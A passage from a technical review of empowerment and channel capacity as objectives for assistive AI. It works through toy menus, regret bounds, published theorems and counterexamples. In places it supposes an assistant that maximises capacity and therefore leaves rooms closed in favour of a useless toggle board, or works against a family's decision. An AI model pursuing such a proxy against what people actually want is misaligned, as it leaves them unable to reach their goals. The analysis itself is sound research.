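In the worst case, then, the agent has no regret, and its whole loss comes from changing its behaviour. The adversary gains nothing by rewarding something impossible, because regret compares the agent only with what it could have done. If the adversary rewards only outcome 3 on Menu A, no behaviour would earn the reward, so the agent stays where it is and loses nothing. On Menu B, if outcome 3 is worth at least 3 units (with one unit of reward offsetting one bit), the agent moves from the centre to button 3 and loses 0.663 bits. By this measure, somebody who wants outcome 3 is better off with Menu A, even though it can't produce that outcome.

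This counts against using Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem to justify raising a human's empowerment. Capacity is the adaptation cost that remains even from the best starting point, so an assistant that gives the human a menu with more capacity raises that cost. The criticism doesn't apply to Eysenbach and colleagues themselves, who compare starting points within one environment and don't propose to choose between environments. They also describe their model of adaptation as idealised, since the agent searches directly among distributions over states, while practical algorithms have to adjust the parameters of a policy.

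In the same paper, Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that an agent that simply picks the best of its learned skills will do worse than it could on many rewards. The distributions that an agent can bring about form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward on states, some corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward. The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each of them is the best behaviour for some task. But they must also all lie at the same divergence from their average, so there can be no more distinct skills than states unless an unusual number of corners happen to share that divergence. With three states and four actions, that means at most three skills, while the polytope can have up to 4³ = 64 corners. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the maximum used only two skills.

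A panel of buttons gives a similar result. Suppose two buttons have outcome probabilities (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1). The panel's capacity is 0.9 bits, and its centre is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). A third button with probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) would have a divergence from the centre of about 0.737 bits. This is less than 0.9, so the maximising distribution would give the button no weight and the capacity would stay the same. The button would raise the chance of getting outcome 3, by far the worst served of the three goals, from 0.1 to 0.5, but an assistant that maximises capacity would have no reason to install it.

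### Regret about what the human wants

Protecting the human against the worst goal requires defining regret in terms of the human's goals. Suppose the assistant must install Menu A or Menu B before anyone knows what the human wants. Its regret for a goal is the probability that the human attains that goal with whichever menu is better for it, minus the probability with the menu the assistant installed.

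| The human wants | Install A | Install B | Install A with probability 0.2, otherwise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Outcome 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Outcome 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The worst-case regret is 0.8 for Menu A and 0.2 for Menu B. An assistant that minimises worst-case regret will therefore install B, while one that maximises capacity will install A.

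The assistant can do slightly better by randomising. If it installs A with probability *x*, its expected regret is 0.2(1 − x) for outcomes 1 and 2 and 0.8x for outcome 3. These are equal at x = 0.2, where the regret is 0.16 for every goal. Any other *x* makes the regret larger for at least one of them. But this improvement exists only before the draw. If the assistant draws A, a person who wants outcome 3 has a regret of 0.8, even though B was more likely. A designer who cares about the result after the draw will install B and accept a regret of up to 0.2.

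The least favourable prior gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest between outcomes 1 and 2 in any proportion. Under this prior, both menus have an expected regret of 0.16, so the assistant gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The menu with the higher expected attainment also changes at 0.2, so at any other probability of outcome 3, the assistant can install the better menu and bring its expected regret below 0.16.

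The two halves of this calculation agree for a general reason. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat such problems as games between a decision maker and Nature, allowing any loss function. From each game they derive another in which the loss is regret. Under fairly broad conditions, the smallest worst-case regret equals the smallest expected regret under a given prior, maximised over all priors.

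If the loss is the forecaster's logarithmic loss, regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the result is the redundancy–capacity theorem. If the loss is 1 for missing the goal and 0 for attaining it, the minimax regret for Menus A and B is 0.16. As with the equal-distance property, the least favourable prior puts weight only on cases where the decision maker's best strategy has the same regret. The last column of the table illustrates this. Capacity is therefore a minimax regret, but for a forecasting loss.

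It doesn't follow that the assistant should minimise its worst-case regret. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on this and remark that minimax approaches are "not without problems". One problem is that a single outcome can determine the choice. Suppose there are 1,001 possible outcomes. One panel can reliably produce any of the first 1,000 but can't produce the last. Another has a button for each outcome that works four times in five and otherwise produces a different one at random. The worst-case regrets are still 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, so minimising the worst case means installing the unreliable panel for the sake of one outcome. The least favourable prior still gives that outcome a probability of 0.2, which nobody would believe without special evidence.

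Under a uniform prior, the reliable panel has an expected attainment of 0.999, compared with 0.8 for the unreliable one, and the ranking by capacity is the same (9.97 bits against 7.25). If the missing outcome were sounding a fire alarm, the unreliable panel might well be better because the alarm is so important. But a designer can express that importance by giving the alarm more weight in an average.

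### A different distribution for each menu

Capacity and minimax regret both involve an optimisation over distributions, but they do it in different places:

- Capacity: max over menus of [max over p(a) of I(A; S′)]
- Minimax regret: max over priors of [min over menus of expected regret]

Minimax regret evaluates both menus under the same prior, the hardest one for the assistant. Capacity evaluates each menu under its own distribution, the one that gives that menu its highest score. Although this input distribution is the least favourable one for the observer, it is the most favourable one for an assistant maximising the score.

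On Menu A, the maximising distribution produces the three outcomes with frequencies 1/2, 1/2 and 0. On Menu B, it produces each with frequency 1/3. If these frequencies are taken to describe what the human wants, the assistant is rating Menu A for a person who never wants outcome 3 and Menu B for a person who wants it a third of the time. But it is the same person, and what they want doesn't depend on which panel the assistant installs. One can fairly reply that the input distribution is only a measuring tool, but accepting this means giving up the claim that the maximum covers the worst goal.

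Maximising expected attainment over priors gives no protection either, since it selects the easiest goal. Minimising over priors is the cautious choice because it selects the hardest goal, which gives scores of 0 for Menu A and 0.8 for Menu B. Replacing the maximum with a minimum doesn't give a cautious version of capacity, however, because the minimum of mutual information over input distributions is zero on every menu.

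Statisticians have a legitimate use for a distribution that depends on the channel. José Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979 for analysts who want the data to determine their conclusions as far as possible. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) describes a reference prior as one that maximises the missing information about an unknown quantity, among the priors compatible with the analyst's assumptions. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains missing information as what an analyst could expect to learn by repeating the experiment more and more times, until the quantity was known exactly.

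The expected information from a single observation is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data, so the prior that maximises it is the one that achieves capacity. The maximising prior can change with more repetitions. If someone had to work out from one look at the lamp whether the human had pressed the switch, the maximising prior would be 0.6 for leaving it alone and 0.4 for pressing it. With many independent looks, each after a repeat of the same action, the data would show almost for certain which action it was. The information gained would then be close to the entropy of the prior, which is largest for an even split.

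A reference prior thus depends on the experiment, so two experiments on the same quantity can have different reference priors. This does little harm when an analyst has already run an experiment and wants a neutral starting point for interpreting it. But it would be a poor way to decide which of two thermometers to buy, because the two would be rated under different assumptions about the weather. The assistant faces the same kind of choice when it compares two panels, so it has to use the same weights on the human's goals for both.

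## What capacity guarantees under a prior on rewards

An assistant that uses the same weights for both panels has a prior on what the human wants, and could calculate the average reward under it directly. Capacity might still be a useful shortcut if higher capacity reliably meant a higher average reward. For priors that treat all states alike, two theorems guarantee a minimum average reward for a given amount of information. This isn't enough for an assistant to choose between menus, because the menu with the lower guaranteed minimum may still give the higher reward.

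### A human who chooses noisily

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, study an assistant that raises a human's effective empowerment, the information that the human's actual behaviour produces. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The human is noisily rational. They take each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the discounted total of reward they can expect after it. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the human picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 5.
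- The prior on rewards is even. Each draw divides a fixed total of reward among the states, and all divisions are equally likely.
- Every state is reachable, and the horizon is long (γ is close to 1).

The theorem is then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where J is the human's average reward under the prior, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *e* is about 2.718. E is the discounted total, over time, of the information that the human's actions carry about later states. It is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Squaring both sides turns effective empowerment into a floor under the squared average reward.

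The proof starts from the distant future. By then, where the human is depends on how they generally behave, not on any single action. Their general behaviour depends on the reward they are pursuing, so an action can carry no more information about the distant future than it carries about the reward.

The next step limits that second quantity. A noisily rational person is hard to predict when their options are nearly equal in value, so their actions reveal much about the reward only if some options are much better than others. Myers and colleagues prove that when someone has *k* options worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at least log *k* − (β/e)².

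The last step, which brings in the average reward, doesn't follow as written. The lemma supports a bound based on the gap between the best and worst options, but the proof replaces that gap with the human's average gain over choosing at random, which is smaller. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other 0, either is equally likely to be the good one, and β is 1. The human's press carries 0.111 nats about which button is good. Their average gain over a random press is 0.231, and the proof's expression, (0.231/e)², allows only 0.007 nats. For a single choice, a standard convexity argument (Jensen's inequality) gives a correct bound:

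information about the reward ≤ β × average gain over choosing at random

In the example, this allows 0.231 nats. So the idea behind the theorem is sound, but the guarantee is usually weaker than the published one.

In either version, the guarantee shrinks as β grows. Someone who never errs will pick the better of two options even when it is only slightly better, so their actions can reveal everything about their goal while very little is at stake.

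The theorem also depends on the long horizon. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between Menu A's buttons produces 1 bit of effective empowerment and gains nothing from it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Menu A violates its assumptions by making outcome 3 unreachable and letting a single press decide the outcome.

The theorem also doesn't apply to capacity. Effective empowerment is never larger than capacity, so a menu can have a large capacity while the human's behaviour produces little information, which makes the lower bound low. Myers and colleagues add that the argument works for some other priors, but in general it needs a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want.

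Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, turned the theorem into a hypothesis about agents, programs that use a language model to choose their actions. They estimated these agents' effective empowerment in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and in web-browsing and tool-use tasks. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance. Adding boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle lowered both effective empowerment, relative to its theoretical maximum, and average reward.

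In the two games, Song and colleagues drew the goals at random from the available positions, which matches the even prior that the theorem assumes. Many of their comparisons are also between agents of different ability or puzzles of different difficulty, and an agent that understands a puzzle will score better on both measures. An assistant instead needs to know whether the same person does better in a situation with more empowerment.

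### The best of several skills

Ji and colleagues prove a floor that does apply to capacity. Their agent has a set of skills before it knows the reward. It then learns the reward and uses the skill with the highest expected return. Its score is the average result:

J = average over rewards r of [max over skills z of Σ ρ_z(s) r(s)]

Here ρ_z(s) is the share of discounted time that skill *z* spends in state *s*. On a panel where one press determines the outcome, each button is a skill and ρ_z is its row in the table. J then has the same form as expected attainment, with random rewards in place of goals. Unlike the agent that Eysenbach and colleagues studied, this one faces no information penalty for changing its behaviour, but it can only use the skills it already has.

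The reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where *b* is a baseline distribution over the states, usually uniform. Because the mean is zero, any skill fixed in advance has an average return of zero. J therefore measures only what the agent gains by choosing after it learns the reward.

The reward variance in each state is set to 1/b(s) so that describing the same world in finer detail doesn't change the result. Suppose there are two states, each with baseline weight 1/2 and so a reward variance of 2. A skill that spends shares p₁ and p₂ of its time in them has a return with variance 2p₁² + 2p₂². If each state is split into two equal halves, the baseline weights fall to 1/4, the reward variances rise to 4, and the variance of the return stays the same. If every state had a reward variance of 1 instead, the split would halve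 the variance of the return. The 1/b(s) scaling therefore avoids the problem that splitting goals causes for individual power, as long as the halves share the old baseline weight. Splitting only one state and then making the baseline uniform again does change the results.

For any set of skills and any distribution over them, the theorem is

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.80

where I is the mutual information between skill and state in nats. The divisor is about 2.02. Since the distribution over skills can be the one that achieves capacity, half the capacity is roughly a floor for J.

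The proof has two main steps:

1. Pick any skill *z*, and compare it with the mixture that chooses a skill at random from the given distribution. The best skill for a reward does at least as well as the better of these two. Both average zero over rewards, so the better of them averages half the expected absolute difference between their returns. That difference is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the sum over states of (ρ_z(s) − m(s))²/b(s), where *m* is the mixture's distribution over states. If its standard deviation is *d*, half the expected absolute difference is d/√(2π), so J is at least that large.
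2. Mutual information is at most *c* times the root mean square of these standard deviations. This follows because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never more than ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is a measure of squared differences between two distributions, and ln(1 + x) is never more than c√x.

On Menus A and B, a uniform baseline over the three outcomes gives every reward a variance of 3. The figures are then as follows:

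| | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in nats | 0.693 | 0.460 |
| Floor for the expected return | 0.344 | 0.228 |
| Floor after step 1 alone | 0.489 | 0.395 |
| Actual expected return of the best button | 0.977 | 1.026 |

Both menus clear their floors comfortably. Menu A has the higher floor, but Menu B has the higher return.

### Width and divergence

Ji and colleagues state that their theorem gives a bound and not a ranking, and they support this with the pair of states described earlier, one with two certain targets and one with three targets that the agent reaches with probability 23/30. However, they take the baseline to be uniform over the targets each state can reach, so the rewards have a variance of 2 in one case and 3 in the other. If both states face rewards with the same standard deviation σ, the two-target state has the higher expected return, 0.564σ against 0.550σ,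 and also the higher capacity. This pair therefore does not show a reversal under a single prior, although Menus A and B do, with expected returns of 0.564σ for A and 0.592σ for B.

Under this prior, Menu B gives the higher return when its buttons work with a probability above 7/9 (about 0.778), and 23/30 is just below that. The threshold was 2/3 when the human valued only one outcome. It is higher here because a human who can't have their favourite outcome can still take the better of the other two.

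Returns and capacity differ because a return is linear in the visit frequencies ρ_z(s). In the triangle of distributions over outcomes, a reward is a direction, and the best button is the point of the menu furthest in that direction. J is the distance the menu extends from its centre, averaged over random directions. Mathematicians call this the menu's *Gaussian width*.

The ends of Menu A's edge are about 24 per cent further from their centre than the corners of Menu B's triangle are from theirs. But the edge extends only along its length, while the triangle extends in every direction. When the human mainly cares about outcome 3, the reward points almost exactly at right angles to the edge, so choosing between Menu A's buttons gains almost nothing.

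Capacity measures the same spread by divergence, which depends on ratios of probabilities, whereas a change in expected reward depends on differences between them. Raising an outcome's probability from 0.001 to 0.011 changes the expected reward by as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. But the divergence between the distributions before and after the change is about 80 times larger in the first case, because the outcome becomes eleven times as likely.

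On the panels, misfires reduce capacity by a larger proportion than expected return. Compared with three perfect buttons, Menu B's misfires reduce the expected return by 30 per cent and the capacity by 58 per cent. The loose plug that makes contact one time in ten has a more extreme effect. It cuts Menu A's expected return to a tenth, from 0.977 to 0.098, but cuts the capacity, and with it the floor, to about a hundredth.

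Experiments by Ji and colleagues fit this. They gave an agent four targets and varied how much extra probability each action put on its own target. The floor was far below the actual return when the actions had little effect, and got closer as the actions became more reliable. Adding targets that the agent could reach with certainty widened the gap. The expected return is 2.06 and the floor is 0.69 with 4 such targets, compared with about 25 and 2.3 with 100. So the theorem is most informative about someone who has reliable control over a few distinct results.

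### Outcomes that lie close together

When outcomes lie in a continuous space, capacity can grow without limit while having a choice becomes almost worthless. In the construction that proves this, each of *K* skills moves the agent in one step from the starting state to its own target, where it stays. The mutual information is then γ log K, because the agent spends a share 1 − γ of its discounted time in the starting state, where the skills cannot be told apart. With a continuum of targets, the information is infinite.

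If all the targets lie within a distance ε of one point, and the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, then the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε, however many skills there are.

A crane that can set a piano down on any of 1,024 marks, all within a millimetre of one spot, has a capacity of 10 bits. A crane that can only put the piano in one of two rooms, five metres apart, has a capacity of 1 bit. If the owner's satisfaction changes by at most one unit per metre, choosing among the marks can raise it by at most 0.002 units, while choosing between the rooms may raise it by as much as 5.

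The lower bound still holds for any finite number of marks if their rewards are independent draws, but then two marks very close together can differ in value as much as two marks in different rooms. Nobody would hold that prior about where a piano should go. Using a prior that treats all states alike means assuming that being near a good outcome is no better than being far from it, which is a strong assumption even though the prior may look like an admission of ignorance.

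Ji and colleagues note that earlier work had found that capacity diverges in continuous spaces and had proposed remedies. One remedy would be to add noise to the outcome, but someone would still have to choose a noise level that matches the distances the person cares about.

### Priors that favour some outcomes

The floor also weakens when the rewards are correlated or have unequal variances, because Ji and colleagues' proof then multiplies it by the square root of the smallest variance in any direction. If the person never cares about some comparison between outcomes, that variance is zero and the floor disappears. For example, if a traveller always values a red car and a blue car equally, the difference between the two rewards has zero variance, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any menu, even one that suits the traveller well.

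For some priors, the return itself falls to zero. For any number of skills and any total reward variance, a prior can put all the variance in a direction that the skills don't affect. The agent's actions then still carry γ log K nats about where it will be, but it gains nothing by choosing among them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for goals that consist of reaching an outcome.

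Menu A, for example, has a higher capacity than Menu B, but the human can gain less from choosing on it. Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 are always worth the same to the human, and the value of outcome 3 differs from theirs by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On Menu A, choosing gains nothing, because both buttons lead to results of equal value. On Menu B, the human presses button 3 when outcome 3 is the better one and another button when it isn't, for an average gain of 0.279σ.

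Merging outcomes 1 and 2 before calculating capacity would solve this, since Menu A's capacity would drop to zero and Menu B's would stay positive. But deciding to merge them, like choosing a sensor, requires a judgement about what the human might want.

### Which goals capacity helps with

Ji and colleagues regard their results as a partial answer to Salge and colleagues' AI Empowerment Hypothesis. The hypothesis holds as a lower bound when there are finitely many states and the prior treats them alike, but it isn't true in general for empowerment as currently defined.

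Even where the lower bound holds, it applies to an average over rewards and does not guarantee anything for a particular goal. Pursuing a goal may also leave a person with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. They warn that an assistant that maximised the family's empowerment could work against that decision.

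Someone who accepts the even prior has little reason to use capacity on a small menu. The table of probabilities used to compute capacity can also be used to compute J, by drawing a reward for each outcome, finding the best button, and averaging over many draws. Information is more useful as a substitute for J when the environment is too large for such a table and an assistant has to estimate the information from observed behaviour. However, the assistant then usually estimates effective empowerment rather than capacity.

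Capacity supports one claim about every goal without needing a prior: it sets an upper limit on what choosing can gain. Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it implies that the best action's expected reward exceeds that of the menu's central distribution by at most √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats. On Menu A with the loose plug, this limit is 0.06. The central distribution produces outcome 1 with probability 0.35, and the best button raises that to 0.40.

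A very low capacity is therefore a reliable sign that a person's choices make little difference to whether they get what they want, whatever that is. They may still get it. For example, a machine whose only button always makes tea has zero capacity, but a person who wants tea will get it.

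## What capacity guarantees when goals are outcomes to be reached

A person who wants the highest reward can settle for second best, but many goals, such as having a parcel arrive, are either reached or not. For goals like this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that capacity limits how often people can get what they want. High capacity doesn't guarantee that they will get it, however. In the main counterexample, the arrangement with the higher capacity makes every goal unattainable.

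### Goal revelation

The proof connects capacity to attainment through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the human's goal and what then happens:

goal revelation = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the goal, drawn from a prior, and ξ is the trajectory, the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. Goal revelation is the average number of bits an observer learns about the goal by watching the trajectory. It is zero if the human acts the same way whatever their goal, and it can't exceed the entropy of the prior, which is 2 bits for four equally likely goals.

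On Menu B under a uniform prior, each goal has its own button, so the outcome carries 0.663 bits of information about the goal, the same amount as about the button. On Menu A, someone who wants outcome 3 tosses a coin to choose a button. The two outcomes are equally frequent, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which will occur. On average, the coin accounts for a third of a bit of this uncertainty and the goal accounts for the other 0.667.

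Goal revelation can fall short of its maximum because people with different goals behave the same way or because their actions misfire. If people who want outcome 3 always press button 1 on Menu A, they behave exactly like people who want outcome 1, which hides 0.667 of the 1.585 bits. On Menu B, each goal leads to different behaviour, but misfires hide 0.922 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the missing information is always the sum of these two losses.

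### Directed information

Over several steps, people respond to what has happened so far, so ordinary mutual information also counts the world's influence on them. Suppose a traffic light changes at random and a pedestrian always does what the light showed one step earlier. Over three steps, the pedestrian's actions carry 2 bits of information about the light, even though they don't affect it.

*Directed information* leaves this out. At each step, it counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already revealed:

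I(A → ξ) = Σ over t of I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

For the pedestrian, every term is zero. In *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) credit the definition to James Massey, who published it in 1990. They trace the idea to Hans Marko's 1960s work on two-way communication, which he applied to the interaction between two monkeys.

For a single step, directed information is ordinary mutual information. Over several steps, the directed information of the human's actual behaviour is the natural version of effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define capacity as the largest value of directed information over all ways of acting, including those that respond to events.

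### The chain of bounds

Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information of actual behaviour ≤ capacity

The last inequality holds because the maximisation includes the human's actual behaviour. Averaged over goals, this behaviour depends on the past, because someone who has just walked towards the kitchen probably wants something there and will keep going. The maximisation covers such behaviour because it includes ways of acting that depend on earlier actions.

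The middle inequality is Massey's result for channels with feedback. The goal can affect the world only through the human's actions, so once an observer knows the actions and earlier states, the goal says nothing more about the next state. Splitting up the information in two different orders then gives

directed information = goal revelation + directed information once the goal is known

The last term is never negative. It measures influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the coin toss on Menu A, which accounts for the difference between 1 bit and 0.667 bits. If people with a given goal never act at random, the term is zero. The argument would fail if an assistant learned the goal some other way, say from the person's sister, and acted on it.

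The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can be about a quantity they usually guess correctly:

1. The observer guesses that the human wanted whichever goal the trajectory attained. This requires that no trajectory attains two goals. Where someone could reach several targets in turn, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first.
2. The guess is correct whenever the human attains their goal. Under a uniform prior over *N* goals, it is therefore correct with probability at least *p*, the average attainment probability.
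3. Whether the guess is correct adds at most h(p) bits of uncertainty, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability *p*. If the guess is wrong, at most N − 1 goals remain, which adds at most (1 − p) log₂(N − 1) bits on average.
4. Subtracting both from the original uncertainty gives the floor:

floor = log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

At ζ = 1, *p* = 2^(individual power) / *N*. A larger ζ replaces *p* with a smaller number, so the bound still holds but is weaker. If *p* is below 1/*N*, the floor is zero.

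| Bits, uniform prior | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| Menu B | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

All four quantities are equal on Menu B because its misfires are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes, which is the worst case Fano's inequality allows for. Menu A scores higher than Menu B on all three measures of information, though only slightly on goal revelation, and lower on the floor, which depends only on attainment.

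The paper is a preprint, and its authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code. One author directed this work and later revised the prose. The authors used Google's Gemini and fresh instances of Claude to look for errors, and take full responsibility for the result.

The proof of the chain of inequalities is sound. The first inequality applies a standard theorem, and the last two need only the definition of a maximum and the chain rule for information. Two of the paper's statements need qualifying. The abstract calls the floor a strictly increasing function of individual power, but the floor stays at zero while individual power is negative. The paper also says that feedback makes the usual data-processing inequality unavailable. Feedback does break the usual proof, but goal revelation still can't exceed the mutual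 information between actions and trajectory, because it is at most the directed information, which never exceeds that mutual information. This weaker bound wouldn't lead to capacity, however, because mutual information can be larger than capacity. In the pedestrian example, the mutual information is 2 bits and the pedestrian's capacity to affect the light is zero.

### How closely capacity determines attainment

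The chain turns capacity into an upper limit on expected attainment under a uniform prior. Menu A has a capacity of 1 bit, so its floor can't exceed 1 bit, and with three goals, expected attainment can't exceed about 0.896. If the capacity were zero, the limit would be 1/3, the same as leaving the outcome to chance.

When Heitzig and Potham's inequality between individual power and capacity holds, expected attainment in a one-step choice is at least 2^C/N, where C is the capacity in bits.

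| Expected attainment, uniform prior | Lowest possible | Actual | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.896 |
| Menu B | 0.528 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Menu A does as badly, and Menu B as well, as its capacity allows. The ranges of performance that their capacities allow overlap widely, so we can't tell from capacity alone which menu is better. With three outcomes, a menu with 1 bit of capacity is certain to beat another only if the other has less than a third of a bit.

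Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold over several steps. The lower limit applies only when every outcome is a goal.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where most outcomes aren't goals. A human stands in a hall with four rooms, and their goal is to enter one particular room. The hall also has a board with seven toggles that are irrelevant to every goal. At each of three steps, the human can try to enter a room, flip one toggle, or wait. The robot decides whether the rooms or the board will respond to the human.

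| | Capacity | Goal revelation | Attainment probability of each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board works, rooms are closed | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Rooms are open, board is frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the board working, the human can flip one of the seven toggles or leave them all alone, which gives eight distinguishable choices at each step. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 different trajectories, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the rooms open, the human can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall, which gives 13 trajectories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises capacity therefore turns on the board and leaves the rooms closed.

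This can happen even on a small board. Two toggles allow 27 trajectories over three steps, or 4.75 bits, which is more than the rooms provide. Adding toggles or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

Effective empowerment avoids the mistake if the human acts only to reach their goal. The directed information is then 2 bits with the rooms open and zero with them closed, because they keep trying a door that doesn't open and their actions change nothing. But if they flip toggles at random when the doors are closed, their directed information rises to 3 log₂ 7 ≈ 8.42 bits. Goal revelation stays at zero because the flips don't depend on which room they wanted. They could raise it to 2 bits by using the toggles to spell out their goal, but they still wouldn't get into the room.

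### Whether the toggles matter to anyone

The conclusion about the board depends on a list of goals that leaves out the toggles. The toggles might control the hall lights, and the human might care which ones are on.

Suppose any final state might be a goal. With the board working, the human can finish with zero, one, two or three toggles flipped, which allows 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 patterns. With the rooms open, they can finish in one of the four rooms or in the hall with the board untouched. The two arrangements allow 68 final states between them. A uniform prior over these gives an expected attainment of 0.94 for the board and 0.07 for the rooms, so averaging over goals now leads to the same choice as maximising capacity. Individual power is also higher for the board, at 6 bits compared with 2.32 for the rooms.

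The example therefore shows that a prior can express the fact that nobody cares about most of the patterns, which capacity has no term for, but not that averaging over goals always avoids capacity's mistake. Under a general prior over the final states, opening the rooms gives the higher expected attainment whenever the human is more likely to want a room than a changed pattern of toggles. A designer who maximises capacity could build in the same judgement by choosing a sensor that records only where the human is.

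Heitzig and Potham's coverage condition, that every state belongs to some goal, doesn't determine whether the board or the rooms give more power either. A single goal of being in the hall covers every pattern on the board. If the designer adds this goal to the four room goals, individual power is 0 bits with the board and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits with the rooms. The board gives more power only if the designer lists many patterns as separate goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that choosing the goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and so lead to "wishful thinking".

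### The rewired interface

The other counterexample has two equally likely goals and an interface that reaches the intended one with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it ends in the same failure state whichever goal the human had. An observer can identify the human's goal when it is reached but learns nothing about it from the failure state, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that each button does what the other did, and the human keeps pressing the same buttons.

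| | Goal revelation | Attainment probability of each goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| Swapped wiring | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

The outcome still identifies the goal after the swap, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer that a human who got outcome 2 wanted outcome 1. Directed information and capacity don't change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of goals, however the outcomes are shuffled among them. Mutual information depends on how much the trajectories differ from goal to goal, not on whether each goal is paired with the right trajectory. So no formula based only on how much the trajectory reveals about the goal can guarantee that people get what they want.

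Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already noticed a one-step version of this problem in *First Contact*. If someone shuffles the keys on a keyboard, the typist's keystrokes still carry as much information about which letters appear. They wanted a program to learn an interface without knowing its user's goal, so they needed a score that would penalise shuffled keys. They added the mutual information between the current state and the user's command, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is hard to understand. The extra term doesn't help if someone consistently presses the wrong keys.

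In a test of the score, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target. The program rotated the direction of movement and searched for the angle with the highest information. It tended to settle on no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which sends the cursor the opposite way.

The study illustrates the problem, but it also shows that people can adapt. Participants generally handled a complete reversal more easily than a rotation of 90 degrees, and one described imagining the opposite of the usual movement. Across users and settings, the average distance to the target tended to be shorter when information was higher (a rank correlation of 0.87). Similarly, a person who notices that the wires are swapped can switch buttons and again reach their goal nine times in ten. The fall to zero matters most when people can't practise, as with an emergency button they will press only once.

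Information predicted task performance less reliably in the data Reddy and colleagues took from earlier studies of keyboards and eye-gaze controls, where the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.43. In one study, an assistant kept players of a spacecraft-landing game from crashing by overriding many of their commands. Players who did well had less influence on the next moment, so the correlation was strongly negative. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues instead measured information about the end of the game, but they point out that choosing the right delay requires knowing when the user's influence is meant to take effect.

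A score meant to guarantee that people can get the outcome they want has to measure attainment, even when they understand their controls. Menu A scores higher than Menu B on both goal revelation and directed information, although the human knows exactly what every button does. Dropping the maximum removes the credit for toggles that nobody uses, but the number of bits still doesn't measure whether the outcome is the one the human wanted.

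### Measuring goal revelation from logs

Fano's inequality needs goals that don't overlap. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two averages. *P* is the probability that the human attains the goal they are pursuing, and *q* is the average share of the goals on the list that a trajectory attains, whether or not the human wanted them. Under a uniform prior,

goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

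The right-hand side is the divergence between succeeding with probability *P* and succeeding with probability *q*, the probability of succeeding by chance. On Menus A and B, it equals the floor from Fano's inequality. The paper proposes calculating the divergence from a deployed system's logs to monitor how much power its users retain, provided the logs record which goal each user was pursuing.

The rewired interface shows why this floor would be a poor monitor by itself. With the correct wiring, *P* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.45, so the floor is 0.654 bits. With the wires swapped, *P* falls to 0 and the floor rises to 0.862 bits, because never succeeding is even further from chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the floor can be positive when people systematically miss their goals, and note that the sign of *P* − *q* shows whether people succeed more or less often than chance. But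 *P* alone already measures how often users get what they want.

### Random menus

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also calculated the whole chain for the random menus described earlier, in 1,000 environments of 50 menus each. Each of a menu's five outcomes is an equally likely goal, and the human always picks the best action.

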